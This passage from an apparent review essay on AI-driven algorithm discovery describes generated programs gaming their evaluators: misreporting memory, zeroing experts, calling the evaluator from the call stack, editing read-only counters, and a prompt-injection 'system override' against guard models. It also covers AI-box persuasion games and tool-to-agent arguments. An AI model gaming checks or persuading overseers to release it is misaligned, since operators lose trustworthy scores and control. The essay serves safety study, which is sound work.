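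A cache keeps recently used data close at hand and needs a rule for what to discard when it is full. In *VULCAN*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2027) had a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, improve such rules over 50 rounds. Several of the resulting programs, including the best one, reported using 16 bytes of memory per stored item for their own records but actually used up to 40. The simulator used the reported figure to decide whether another item would fit, so these caches held more than their stated capacity.

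The size of the false gain depends on item size. Suppose each item takes 100 bytes and the cache has a million bytes. With 40 bytes of records per item, the cache should hold about 7,100 items, but if the program reports only 16 bytes, the simulator lets in about 8,600, which is 21 per cent more without any improvement in the rule. Dwivedula and colleagues corrected the programs by hand. The best one still beat FIFO, which throws out the oldest item first, by between 1.2 and 13.66 per cent on the ten workloads they tried.

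The cache exploit may be the most worrying of the group because it looked like progress. A fourfold gain in solar energy would raise suspicion, but the researchers were hoping for a somewhat better cache. Published cases include only the exploits that somebody noticed, so small ones are probably underrepresented.

Some large language models consist of many smaller networks called experts, only a few of which process any given piece of text. Operators spread the experts over many processors and want every processor to be equally busy. Cheng and colleagues scored candidate programs for this task partly on balance, measured as the average processor load divided by the highest. The language model writing the programs achieved high balance by giving zero weight to 97 per cent of the experts, which left little work to balance but would make the model containing those experts useless.

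Cheng and colleagues fixed this by requiring every expert to have at least one copy running. With this rule in place, a search still found a program that was a large, genuine improvement. It matched the balance of a private program from a leading AI company and rearranged the experts in 1.51 milliseconds instead of 19.5.

*Programs that called their own evaluator.* *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel, 2026) compares ways of running a discovery loop. One of its test problems, CloudCast, is to copy data between cloud providers as cheaply as possible. A plan that costs c dollars scores 1/(1 + c). The best genuine programs scored about 0.01, or a cost of about $99.

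Some programs written by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored above 0.015, which corresponds to less than about $66. Sakarvadia and colleagues read the code and found that one of these programs searched its call stack, the list of functions currently running, for the evaluator that had started it. It looked for functions with names such as "sim", "eval" and "runner", then tried to use them to score several plans itself and submit the best. This wouldn't work on a real cloud, which has no such evaluator.

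Sakarvadia and colleagues responded by discarding every result above 0.015. This was enough for their comparison, but a cap lets through any exploit with a modest gain and would throw out a real breakthrough. Running each candidate in a separate process would fix the problem at its source, because the evaluator's functions wouldn't appear in the candidate's call stack.

### Letting the model change less

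Each repair above fixed one flaw after someone had found it. Another approach is to limit what the model may change, which makes some exploits impossible to write. Cheng and colleagues compared searches in which the model rewrites the whole file with searches in which it makes limited edits to marked sections. They found that full rewrites produced exploits more often and that these exploits were harder to spot.

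They give two examples of exploits that came from full rewrites. In a problem about placing models on graphics processors at low cost, a full rewrite deleted the variable that held the memory limit. Whenever the program tried to read the missing limit, it caught the resulting error and carried on, so the limit no longer applied. Under limited edits, the operators can keep that variable outside the section the model may change. In their version of CloudCast, the model was supposed to improve only the function that finds a route, but a full rewrite left out some of the data, which cut the cost by 90 per cent. These examples show how the extra freedom led to exploits, but not how much more often it did so.

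Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend starting with limited edits and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more variety. They also suggest removing code that the search doesn't need before allowing a rewrite. In the terms of the oracle proposals, this limits affordances without shortening the answer.

Dwivedula and colleagues measured what such limits cost. They gave a language model different amounts of freedom on the same cache problem and the same ten workloads:

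| What the model could write | Best improvement over FIFO | Faults |
|---|---|---|
| The whole rule, over 50 rounds of search | 1.2 to 13.66 per cent, after repair | Several programs under-reported their memory |
| Any part of the code, as an agent with tools | 0.2 to 23 per cent | Four of ten programs changed counters they were only supposed to read, and one had a serious memory bug |
| Only the final choice among eight items picked by LRU | 0.05 to 7.76 per cent | No safety faults |
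| Only the final choice among eight items picked by FIFO | 0.01 to 0.19 per cent | No safety faults |

LRU is a standard rule that discards the least recently used item. On its own it beats FIFO by 0.04 to 7.53 per cent, so the model in the third row added almost nothing. The memory bug in the second row never appeared during testing, so a program can pass every test and still be unsafe.

VULCAN, built by Dwivedula and colleagues, is a compromise between these extremes. The model writes only small functions that rank options or calculate a value, while trusted code written by people handles memory and keeps the statistics those functions use. The model must write in a restricted language without pointers, recursion or unlimited loops, so every valid program stops and none can corrupt memory. For particular workloads, the resulting rules reduced cache misses by up to half compared with existing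 rules.

This uses the option that Alfonseca and colleagues' proof left open, which is to run only programs that people can verify. But the guarantee covers only how a program runs. A program that designs floating solar panels can be safe to run and still exploit the score, even if it is written in a restricted language.

### Exploits without a motive

In 2012, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom feared that an oracle rewarded for good answers might seize control of the reward and collect it without answering anything. That would require a system that represents its reward and prefers to have more of it. The exploits above also produce a high score without the work, but most of them don't require such a system.

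In the simplest case, random variation in the scores misleads the search even though no candidate is flawed. Cheng and colleagues used a simulator of a data-centre network that randomly varies start times, so the same program gets a different score on each run. If 100 equally good programs have normally distributed scores, the highest score will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above their true quality. A search that keeps the top scorer would then record an improvement that doesn't exist. Cheng and colleagues recommend scoring each candidate several times and using the median. With five runs per program, the expected error in this example falls to about 1.3 standard deviations of a single run's score.

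Flaws in the evaluator work in the same way, except that the gain persists when the program runs again. A load balancer that skips a few experts because of a bug scores slightly higher, as does a circle packing whose circles overlap within the evaluator's tolerance. Selection over many rounds could turn the load balancer into a program that skips 97 per cent of the experts.

Researchers using evolutionary search saw this long before language models could write code. Dharna and colleagues recount an example from an earlier collection of such anecdotes, in which a search algorithm varied how a six-legged robot moved and found that it could travel quickly on its back, without its feet touching the ground. The algorithm changed a controller's settings and kept those that worked, so it had no preferences that could explain the result.

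Training on rewards can produce behaviour that looks even more deliberate. In another account, researchers trained agents to fight battles in the computer game StarCraft II, and the rewards rose as expected. But the agents had learned to run outside the area that the training software controlled, and the game's built-in player then took over their units and fought for them. The training had only reinforced a movement that led to more victories, though it might look like delegation to an observer. The researchers fixed the problem by changing the software so that the built-in player no longer took over.

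Selection can spread and refine an exploit only after the generator has written it. An operator that changed code by fixed rules could easily produce floating panels, a smaller number in a memory report or a weight of zero. It would almost never produce a program that searches the call stack for functions called "eval", as the CloudCast programs did. That exploit depends on what the language model learned from human code, including how people usually name the parts of a test. This doesn't show that the model had a lasting goal. Its earlier training may have taught it to take such shortcuts, as Helff and colleagues' experiments with weak verifiers suggest.

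The agents in the cache experiment raise the same question, because four of the ten changed counters they were only supposed to read. Each agent worked alone on the code until it had used up its budget, so there was no population of competing programs through which a lucky accident could spread. The agents may have misunderstood which parts of the simulator they could edit, or they may have changed the counters because it improved their results. Dwivedula and colleagues classify the changes as failures to respect the rules of the surrounding system, which fits either explanation.

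Sakarvadia and colleagues already have the fresh candidates to test this for the CloudCast exploit. Alongside their search loops, they ran the model many times in parallel on the same starting program, without showing it any earlier results. If programs that look for the evaluator were common in those runs, selection couldn't be the cause.

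## What answers do once people read and use them

The winning answer affects the world because people read it and act on it, even if the box holds, the evaluator has no flaws and the answer is correct. Early critics of boxing thought this was the design's main weakness, since an oracle confined to a text channel can still talk to its operators, who can let it out.

### The AI-box experiments

In 2002, Yudkowsky kept meeting people who wanted to seal a powerful AI in hardware until its makers were sure it was safe. He replied that the AI would persuade them to release it. When they insisted nothing it could say would persuade them, he offered to play the AI himself.

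In Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment, two people talk in a private text channel for at least two hours, one playing the AI and the other a gatekeeper. Only the gatekeeper can release the AI, and he may be as determined as he likes beforehand to refuse. If he doesn't release it, the AI player pays him an agreed sum. Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell for $10 in March 2002 and against David McFadzean for $20 that July, and both gatekeepers released him.

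Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules after the second game. The AI player may promise anything within the story but can't offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper may be illogical or drop out of character but must keep talking, and tricking him into typing the words of release doesn't count. Neither player may reveal anything but the result unless both agree. Yudkowsky wanted secrecy because anyone who read the winning argument could claim it wouldn't have worked on them. The only hint he later gave was that he used no special trick and "just did it the hard way".

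Yudkowsky played three more games after people began offering stakes in the thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the other two and then stopped. Even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample, which they weren't, three wins in five games would be compatible with a true success rate from about 15 to 95 per cent. The gatekeeper who lost the third game later wrote that he had deliberately been indifferent to the money. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a serious outside reason to win.

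In other people's games, the AI player has won some and lost others. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports two wins for the AI player and recommends preparing a script. In *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player lost to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting. Players choose whether to write up their games, so these reports can't show how often the AI player wins.

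The games count against the claim that no words could change a determined gatekeeper's mind, since a few gatekeepers who made that claim were persuaded. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The games are weaker evidence about a real laboratory, because the rules remove its ordinary protections. A commenter on the frustrated player's post wrote that he would answer a real boxed AI by thinking overnight and consulting other people. Under the rules, the gatekeeper can't consult anyone, and if he asks for a week to think, the game skips ahead a week.

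Under the rules, the AI player also doesn't win if the gatekeeper accepts a blueprint for a machine that would obviously help the AI escape. The games test whether a person will knowingly agree to a release, so they don't cover the case in which he takes a useful answer and builds what it describes.

### Chess advisers that may want the player to lose

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2021) proposes an experiment that a laboratory can repeat and measure. A chess player receives advice from a program far stronger than the player. A random draw decides whether the advice is meant to make the player win or lose, and the player knows the odds but not the result.

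The experimenters could test whether the advice has any effect by having the player choose a move first, then either keep it or switch to one the adviser suggests. Miller and colleagues would start with computer players, because training takes millions of games, and bring in humans once the advisers existed.

The main quantity to measure is how likely the adviser must be to be friendly before listening pays. Suppose the player wins half of all games alone, 90 per cent by following a friendly adviser and 5 per cent by following a deceptive one. With probability p of a friendly adviser, obeying blindly is better than playing alone only if

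0.9p + 0.05(1 − p) > 0.5

which requires p to be above about 53 per cent. If the player could recognise a deceptive adviser in half the games and ignore it from the start, without ever rejecting a friendly one, the threshold would fall to 36 per cent. The drop measures how much the player's own judgement is worth. Miller and colleagues would consider it worse news for oracles if players ignored every adviser with less than a 40 per cent chance of being friendly than if the threshold were 20 per cent.

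A deceptive adviser has to give good advice often enough to keep the player's trust, but too much good advice may put the player in a winning position. A friendly adviser can have trouble being believed when the best move looks bizarre to a human, because a deceptive adviser could offer the same reassurances. A player in a hopeless position should take any advice, so experimenters would have to exclude those positions.

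In late 2023, members of LessWrong played a few games of this kind under the name "deception chess", using human advisers, some of whom were told to mislead. They played too few games to estimate a threshold.

The chess player has to act before finding out whether the advice was good, so chess is a closer model than circle packing for advice on policy or research strategy, where nobody can check the answer immediately.

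### How persuasive current systems are

A person played the AI in Yudkowsky's games. Researchers can now measure how persuasive real AI systems are. The largest comparison with skilled humans is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which covers four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with a human or an AI that argued for the proposal, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table gives the average change in agreement compared with that group.

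| Who argued for the proposal | Preparation | Change in agreement, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | Chose the topics, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching (43 of 56) | A further 8 hours with a tool built around the AI | 9.7 |
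| AI limited to human speed and message length | Prompt only | about 10 |
| AI without limits | Prompt only | about 13 to 14 |

Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the human groups.

The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods, since the share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether they felt their partner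 had lied.

A fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

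These figures make it more credible that an oracle could persuade its operator to release it, though they don't confirm that old worry. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that a misaligned AI might persuade the people who audit it, but their participants weren't auditors. They had no duty to resist, hadn't resolved beforehand to do so, and lost little by changing their minds. On the other hand, the effect fades within months, which wouldn't help an operator who only has to be persuaded once to release the AI.

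### Why scored code is different

Almost none of the conditions that made the AI persuasive in these experiments apply to a candidate program. The program goes first to an evaluator, which runs it and can't be persuaded. A person may later read the winning program, but it can't answer objections or make 37 claims over six turns of conversation. In most pipelines, persuasive text doesn't raise the score either.

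Hackenburg and colleagues tested only conversations, so we can only infer how far their results apply to written code. Their speed-limited AI was still as persuasive as trained debaters, which suggests that restricting how much an AI can communicate reduces its persuasiveness without eliminating it.

The generator's prose can still influence people who use the pipeline, for example through comments in the winning code. Novikov and colleagues print edits from their matrix-multiplication search in which one comment reads "Increase scale slightly for better exploration", but the code below it multiplies the scale by 0.2. The comment may be left over from an intermediate version, because the printed changes combine 15 rounds of edits. The program worked, but its comments could mislead an engineer about why it worked.

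Summaries are likely to matter more. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to explore nearly 6,000 candidates in three weeks. Reading them at one a minute would take about 100 hours, so most users will want a summary, and a language model is the obvious tool for writing it. Its explanation of why one design is better, and perhaps why a strange result is nothing to worry about, can persuade the person who decides what to install.

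Users can now also operate the pipeline through a conversation. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) describes an add-on that lets coding agents such as Claude Code work with AlphaEvolve. An engineer can then discuss the run with an agent, so the experiments on persuasion become relevant again. Google Cloud's *Execute and monitor results* calls structured monitoring of runs "imperative" because the search doesn't follow the same path each time. That monitoring is most useful as a safeguard if its figures come directly from the evaluator's records rather than from a model's account of them.

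### Adoption without persuasion

Engineers can install a program because it scored well, even if it contains no comments and nobody has described it to them. The program then affects everyone who depends on the system it runs in.

In May 2025, Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule had been running in Google's data centres for more than a year. The rule recovered, on average, 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing resources. A scheduler decides which machine runs which job, and a poor choice can leave a machine with idle processors but no free memory, so it can't accept more work.

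The same announcement describes a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication in a kernel (a piece of code) used to train Gemini. This made the kernel 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent, which implies that the kernel had taken up roughly a twentieth of that time. Since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, the pipeline has slightly reduced the time needed to train its own successors. AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, a widely used component of language models, by up to 32.5 per cent, and removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Google's own AI chip.

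The checks varied with the type of answer:

- **Scheduling rule.** According to VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaEvolve*, a simulator of the data centres scored the candidates on historical workloads.
- **Kernel.** The evaluator measured actual running time on TPUs, using realistic sizes of matrix.
- **Circuit.** The modified design had to pass verification that it still worked correctly before Google included it in the chip.

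The circuit needed the strictest check because nobody can repair a chip after manufacture, whereas engineers can reinstall an old scheduling rule. An arithmetic circuit also has an exact specification. If it takes two 8-bit numbers, software can test all 65,536 combinations. For larger numbers, engineers can use tools that prove two designs equivalent.

By May 2026, Novikov and colleagues described AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, said that one of its circuits was so "counterintuitive" yet efficient that it went directly into the silicon. A revised rule for merging stored data in Google's Spanner database cut write amplification, the amount written to storage relative to the amount requested, by 20 per cent. AlphaEvolve also found better rules for discarding data from caches in two days, after earlier efforts by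 people had taken months. The announcement doesn't explain how Google checked the cache rules, which matters because Dwivedula and colleagues found programs that under-reported their memory use on the same type of problem.

Google released AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026. FM Logistic, a warehouse company, reports that its routes are 10.4 per cent more efficient than before, saving staff more than 15,000 kilometres of travel a year. Klarna reports that one of its models trains twice as fast. Not every published gain comes from a working installation. AlphaEvolve helped a neural network find workable solutions to a power-grid problem in over 88 per cent of cases, up from 14 per cent, but Google says the potential to stabilise grids was demonstrated in simulations.

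Google and its customers supplied all of these figures, and a company is more likely to announce a success than a rule it had to withdraw. The figures are good evidence that organisations install what pipelines produce, but weaker evidence of how often the results disappoint.

### What a score leaves unknown

A test score measures the quantities people included, on the cases they supplied. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) makes the general point that passing a check strongly supports a result only if the evaluator is reliable. For deployed code, the evaluator also has to test under conditions similar to those in which the code will run.

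Google's scheduling gain shows why an average isn't enough. Saving 0.7 per cent of computing resources for a year is worth about two and a half days of the whole fleet's work. If a rule achieved that saving but stopped the fleet for three days during a rare combination of failures, the lost work would exceed the saving. A simulator that replays months without such an episode would score it as highly as a rule without this flaw.

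The score may leave out other effects entirely. A scheduler could save memory by making a small group of jobs wait much longer, or a faster kernel could draw more power. These programs do exactly what the evaluator measured, so they aren't exploits like the solar panels that floated in mid-air. To find such side effects, engineers can first install a program on a small share of machines and watch quantities that the score left out, keeping the old version ready in case they need to switch back.

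Choosing the score for a business forecast also means choosing a policy. Coolblue, a Dutch online shop, used AlphaEvolve to improve its predictions of demand over the next 28 days. Its score penalised forecasts that were too low more heavily than ones that were too high, because running out of stock is costly. The resulting program helps decide how much the shop buys. Because the shop can't sell what it hasn't stocked, the forecast can be partly self-fulfilling.

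Customers of the cloud service write and run their own evaluators, so the quality of the check now depends on each customer. A director at JetBrains, which makes software for programmers, says its engineers still own the benchmark, the review and the decision to release. This leaves people responsible for what the score can't cover. It works only while they have enough time, and a pipeline that routinely produces candidates gives them more to review.

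### Questions whose correct answers are dangerous

More checking doesn't help if the danger is what people can do with a correct answer. In 2012, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom distinguished between predictions, which ask an oracle what will happen, and problems, which ask it how to achieve something. Both can be dangerous. A correct prediction of when a bank will run out of cash could help a speculator bring it down sooner. The solution to a problem, however, is a method that anyone who obtains it may be able to use. Discovery pipelines mostly answer problems, since users give them something to maximise.

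In drug discovery, a small change to a score can turn a useful question into a dangerous one. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) described an experiment they ran for a conference on new technologies and chemical weapons. Their company used a generative model to propose molecules and other models to score them. The score normally rewarded a predicted medical effect and penalised predicted toxicity. For the experiment, they changed it to reward predicted toxicity instead of penalising it.

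In less than six hours, the system produced about 40,000 molecules that met the threshold. The list included known chemical weapons and new molecules that the models predicted to be more toxic. Urbina and colleagues made none of them. The scores were predictions by trained models, so some of the new molecules probably scored high because of model errors. Designing a molecule on a computer is also much easier than making it. The known weapons are stronger evidence than the new molecules because their toxicity was already established.

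A person changed what the score rewarded, and the search then worked as designed. The result did not require the system to have goals or the evaluator to have a flaw. Confining the system to a box would not have prevented this, because the harmful content was the answer the user requested.

Urbina and colleagues recommended that owners of such models control access to them, for example by offering them only through an online interface. They also suggested a hotline for reporting misuse and better ethics training for scientists. Since then, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the international ban, has set up an expert working group on AI. Several developers of large language models now test whether a new model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. In May 2025, Anthropic added filters that block a narrow range of requests about such weapons.

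These filters were designed for models that answer people directly, and they cover pipelines less well. A company that hosts the generator can screen the problem description and the candidates, but in the arrangement Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius describe, the evaluator runs on the customer's side and returns only scores. Open-source pipelines can run with open models, and then no company can screen anything. Controls on the sale of dangerous chemicals apply in both cases, because they don't depend on who or what proposed the molecule.

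## Pressure to give the system more access and more tools

Most of the safeguards discussed so far work only while the system's owners leave them in place. Early writers expected owners to loosen them but disagreed about why.

### Why a tool might not stay a tool

In 2012, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom identified competition as a source of this pressure. A developer who boxes a system, restricts the questions put to it and checks its answers will move more slowly than a less careful rival, so a race rewards taking fewer precautions.

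*Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2015), a survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, described why an owner would be tempted to give an oracle more access even without competitors. Someone has to read the oracle's answers and carry them out, and the system would be far more useful to its owner if it did this itself. In automated trading, for example, decisions take fractions of a second, too fast for a person to keep up.

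Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had defended tools by distinguishing them from agents. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, but a tool then shows the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores routes and displays the best one but has no reason to trick the driver into taking it.

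Armstrong argued in *Tools want to become agents* that such a tool might still recommend being turned into an agent. Suppose somebody asks it for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources she has. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be cleverer than anyone who would otherwise carry out the plan. If it is, the best plan for almost any goal is to turn the tool into an agent that pursues that goal. The plan could also do this indirectly, by getting people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

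A commenter objected that a tool told to do something finite and then stop would stop, just as Google Maps doesn't give directions to Timbuktu when asked for Tunbridge Wells. The reply was that a tool can stop after suggesting a plan, and the plan can still turn it into an agent. This argument applies only to a system that searches over plans of action and treats itself as one of the means of carrying them out, so it doesn't apply to a search for circle packings, which chooses only among arrangements of circles.

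Another commenter asked how to keep people from making a tool more of an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". This worry applies even to an ordinary tool.

The essayist Gwern Branwen gives two further reasons in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. His economic argument uses Amdahl's law, by which speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps take up more of the total time. If a person's approval takes a fraction h of the total time, speeding up the machine can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. Suppose a candidate takes one minute to write, one to score and one for a person to read. Removing the reader makes the loop 1.5 times as fast. Once the model and the evaluator are ten times faster, removing the reader makes the loop six times as fast.

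His other argument is that agents find better answers. An agent can choose what to compute, which data to examine, how long to continue and when to look something up. It can also answer without doing any of this, so the best agent should never do worse than the best tool. He adds that the agent needs enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help. Actions also use time and computing power, which matters when the budget is fixed.

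K. Eric Drexler took the opposite view in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected general intelligence to arrive as a large collection of services, each built for a bounded task with limited time and resources. One of these services could develop new ones, so AI research could accelerate without any single system that had lasting goals. On this account, a unified agent offers customers nothing extra, because they want particular jobs done and competition favours providers who do them cheaply and predictably.

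Gwern and Drexler disagree mainly about what customers are buying. Gwern argues that nobody really wants good directions from Google Maps, because people want to reach their destination without driving.

### What generators received, 2023 to 2026

Discovery pipelines provide a record to compare with these predictions, because developers publish what their generators could see, edit and run.

According to a comparison reprinted by Georgiev and colleagues, FunSearch used small models and gained nothing from larger ones, whereas AlphaEvolve benefits from the best models available. A likely reason is that FunSearch's prompts contained little except earlier solutions, so a better model had little information to use. Georgiev and colleagues would also like AlphaEvolve to choose its own hyperparameters, the settings that govern the search, and they describe this as a significant step toward greater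 autonomy.

Both systems ask the model for a single reply. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) replaces the single reply with a session of a coding agent, a model that can read files and run programs. In the paper's system, Vesper, a fixed rule still picks the parent program. The agent then gets a working copy of the whole code repository and up to an hour to improve it. It can run the evaluation, look at the errors and fix its code before submitting. Operators can also let it query a database of past attempts.

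In *AgentDiscover*, Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026) let the agent direct the search as well. They find it ironic that systems meant to surpass human designs rely on a search procedure that people fixed in advance. Their agent decides which earlier candidates to study, which ideas to abandon and when to stop. A database stores every idea, candidate and lesson, and the agent chooses what to retrieve by querying it.

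When the agent stalls, or when rereading its accumulated context would cost more than starting fresh, it writes down a lesson and ends the session. A new agent then continues with an empty context and the same database. Between sessions, a separate agent can read the transcripts and write advice on how to search. People still supply the problem, the budget and the evaluator.

| | FunSearch (2023) | AlphaEvolve (2025) | Vesper (May 2026) | AgentDiscover (October 2026) |
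|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees | Two earlier programs | Several programs, their scores and background material | The repository, including the evaluation code | Public problem files, all past attempts, notes from earlier sessions |
| Edits | One function of 10 to 20 lines | Up to hundreds of lines | Anything in its workspace | A marked section of one program, plus its own tools and notes |
| Runs | Nothing | Nothing | Tests and the evaluation | Its own experiments; the official evaluator only through a server |
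| Works for | One reply | One reply | Up to an hour | Up to 16 hours, depending on the problem |
| Who picks the starting point | A fixed rule | A fixed rule | A fixed rule | The agent |

Access didn't grow in every row of the table. AgentDiscover's agent can edit less than Vesper's, and it can't read the evaluation code. Developers also didn't all move in the same direction. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe CORAL, an April 2026 system whose agents already directed their own search, and AlgoEvo, a September system in which a fixed rule still chooses which earlier design the agent works from.

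All of these additions are for work on the assigned problem. None of the four systems lets the generator install the winning program or act on anything outside the search, but this limit depends partly on instructions. AgentDiscover removes the agent's web tools by default, but its container keeps the network connection that the agent needs to reach its model, and the prompt forbids using the internet to look up results.

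### Candidates that could call a language model

Georgiev and colleagues also tried giving candidate programs more access by letting them call language models while they ran. In one trial, programs had to identify hidden mathematical functions, earning 1,000 units of play money for each correct guess. A program could pay 1 unit for the function's value at a point, or 10 units to ask a simple question of a model called the Oracle, which knew the function but had instructions not to reveal it. Another model, which didn't know the function, also answered questions for 10 units. Scoring one program took hundreds of calls, so the researchers had to use very cheap models.

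Early programs asked sensible questions, such as whether the function was periodic. Later ones worded their questions so that the Oracle included the formula in its explanation, and the search then optimised for getting it quickly. Georgiev and colleagues responded by restricting the Oracle to "yes" or "no" and counting any other reply as "yes". This is the low-bandwidth remedy from the oracle literature, used here to keep the formula secret. It stopped the leak, but the cheap model often answered wrongly. The final programs did better than programs without model access, though they were less reliable than the researchers had hoped.

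The other trial was a logic puzzle with three guards and three doors hiding $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and one is truthful only about the prize behind Door A. A program could ask two yes-or-no questions before opening a door. Cheap language models played the guards in all 36 arrangements. The search found a logically perfect strategy within minutes, but it earned only $83 on average because the models couldn't reliably answer its convoluted questions.

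Rewording the questions raised the average to $94. The generator then proposed prompt injection, which is text written to override a model's instructions. Its stated plan included "we attack the framework of the simulation itself". The winning question was worded as a critical system override that ordered the guard to tell the truth, and it earned $110 every time.

The guards were part of the evaluator, so the extra access gave the candidates a way to influence their own score. The question, like the programs that searched the call stack, depended on what the generator had learned in training, in this case how language models respond to text. Selection then favoured the question because only the money counted toward the score.

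### Circle packing with 40 million tokens

Ishibashi and colleagues compared Vesper on the problem of packing 26 circles with OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve that asks the model for single replies. They gave each system a budget of 40 million tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write, and ran each setting twice. The table shows Vesper without its two optional features, database queries and a check for evaluator exploitation.

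| System and model | Candidates | Tokens per candidate | Cost | Best valid sum of radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve, GPT-5.2 | 1,671 | 23,900 | $107 | 2.41852 |
| OpenEvolve, GPT-5.2-Codex | 1,510 | 26,500 | $245 | 2.54142 |
| OpenEvolve, GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | 1,487 | 26,900 | $27 | 2.48092 |
| Vesper, GPT-5.2-Codex | 452 | 89,600 | $391 | 2.63599 |
| Vesper, GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | 110 | 369,600 | $42 | 2.63586 |

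With the same model and the same number of tokens, generating fewer candidates and doing more work on each gave much better results. Agent sessions cost more per token, so Ishibashi and colleagues also raised OpenEvolve's budget to 146 million tokens, which cost as much as Vesper's run. OpenEvolve produced 4,239 candidates and reached only 2.502. With the larger model, Vesper matched AlphaEvolve's result for about $38.

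The baseline was weak, though. OpenEvolve's best result only matches the simple grid from the start of the circle-packing example, which has a sum of 2.54142, to five decimal places, and its other two results are worse. In the results that Farahbakhsh and colleagues collect, OpenEvolve reached 2.6293 with a different model, Claude Opus 4.6, and at most 100 candidates. The gain from agents on this problem is therefore probably real but smaller than the table suggests.

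Without the exploitation check, GPT-5.2-Codex agents produced programs that scored more than 10 billion, although no valid packing can reach 3. Ishibashi and colleagues had to discard every score above 3 to find the best valid result. The check is a second agent, running on the cheaper model. It reads each scored candidate and bars it from becoming a parent if it exploits the evaluator. It flagged about 8 per cent of the candidates from GPT-5.2-Codex, and about 17 per cent when the agents could query the database. It flagged none from GPT-5.1-Codex-mini.

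Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models exploit evaluators more often. The difference between these two models is unlikely to be due to luck. If the smaller model's true rate were also 8 per cent, and its exploits were independent, the chance of finding none in 101 candidates would be less than 1 in 3,000. But comparing two models on one problem can't establish a trend, and the counts include only exploits that a weaker model detected. Helff and colleagues found the opposite order in another family of models, with GPT-5 nano taking far more shortcuts on their puzzles than GPT-5.

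They report the same best valid packing for the stronger model, 2.63599, with or without the check, although they also say the check improved its search. The main benefit was that nobody had to correct the winner by hand. The smaller model had no exploits to catch, so the check only used up tokens, and the best result fell from 2.63586 to 2.62721.

Access to the database had no clear benefit either. With the check on, both models did worse when their agents could read the full history. In principle an agent can ignore a database that doesn't help, as Gwern's argument requires, but these agents used part of a fixed budget to read it.

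### How far simple sampling gets

Both sides of the Vesper comparison used evolutionary search, so it can't show how much the evolution contributed. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, compared evolution with a much simpler method that repeatedly gives the model only the problem description and keeps the best program. They used 600 logged runs with GPT-5 mini, covering three evolutionary methods on five problems, and none of the generators was an agent.

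A prompt in an evolutionary search contains earlier programs, so each new candidate used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for a fresh sample. Comparisons that allow both sides the same number of candidates therefore give evolution about six times as many tokens. When Oved and colleagues matched the tokens instead, evolution won by 5 per cent or less in 11 of the 15 combinations of method and problem, and sampling was slightly ahead in one. Evolution won by 23 to 28 per cent in the other three, which were all on a version of the smallest-triangle problem that LabBook worked on.

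The result depended on checking the winning programs. On a problem about scheduling database transactions, one evolutionary method appeared to beat sampling fivefold, but its best program had scheduled only 3 of 300 transactions. With such programs excluded, the lead was 2 per cent. However, the budgets favoured sampling, which had almost stopped improving on most problems while evolution was still gaining, so Oved and colleagues treat evolution's margins as lower bounds.

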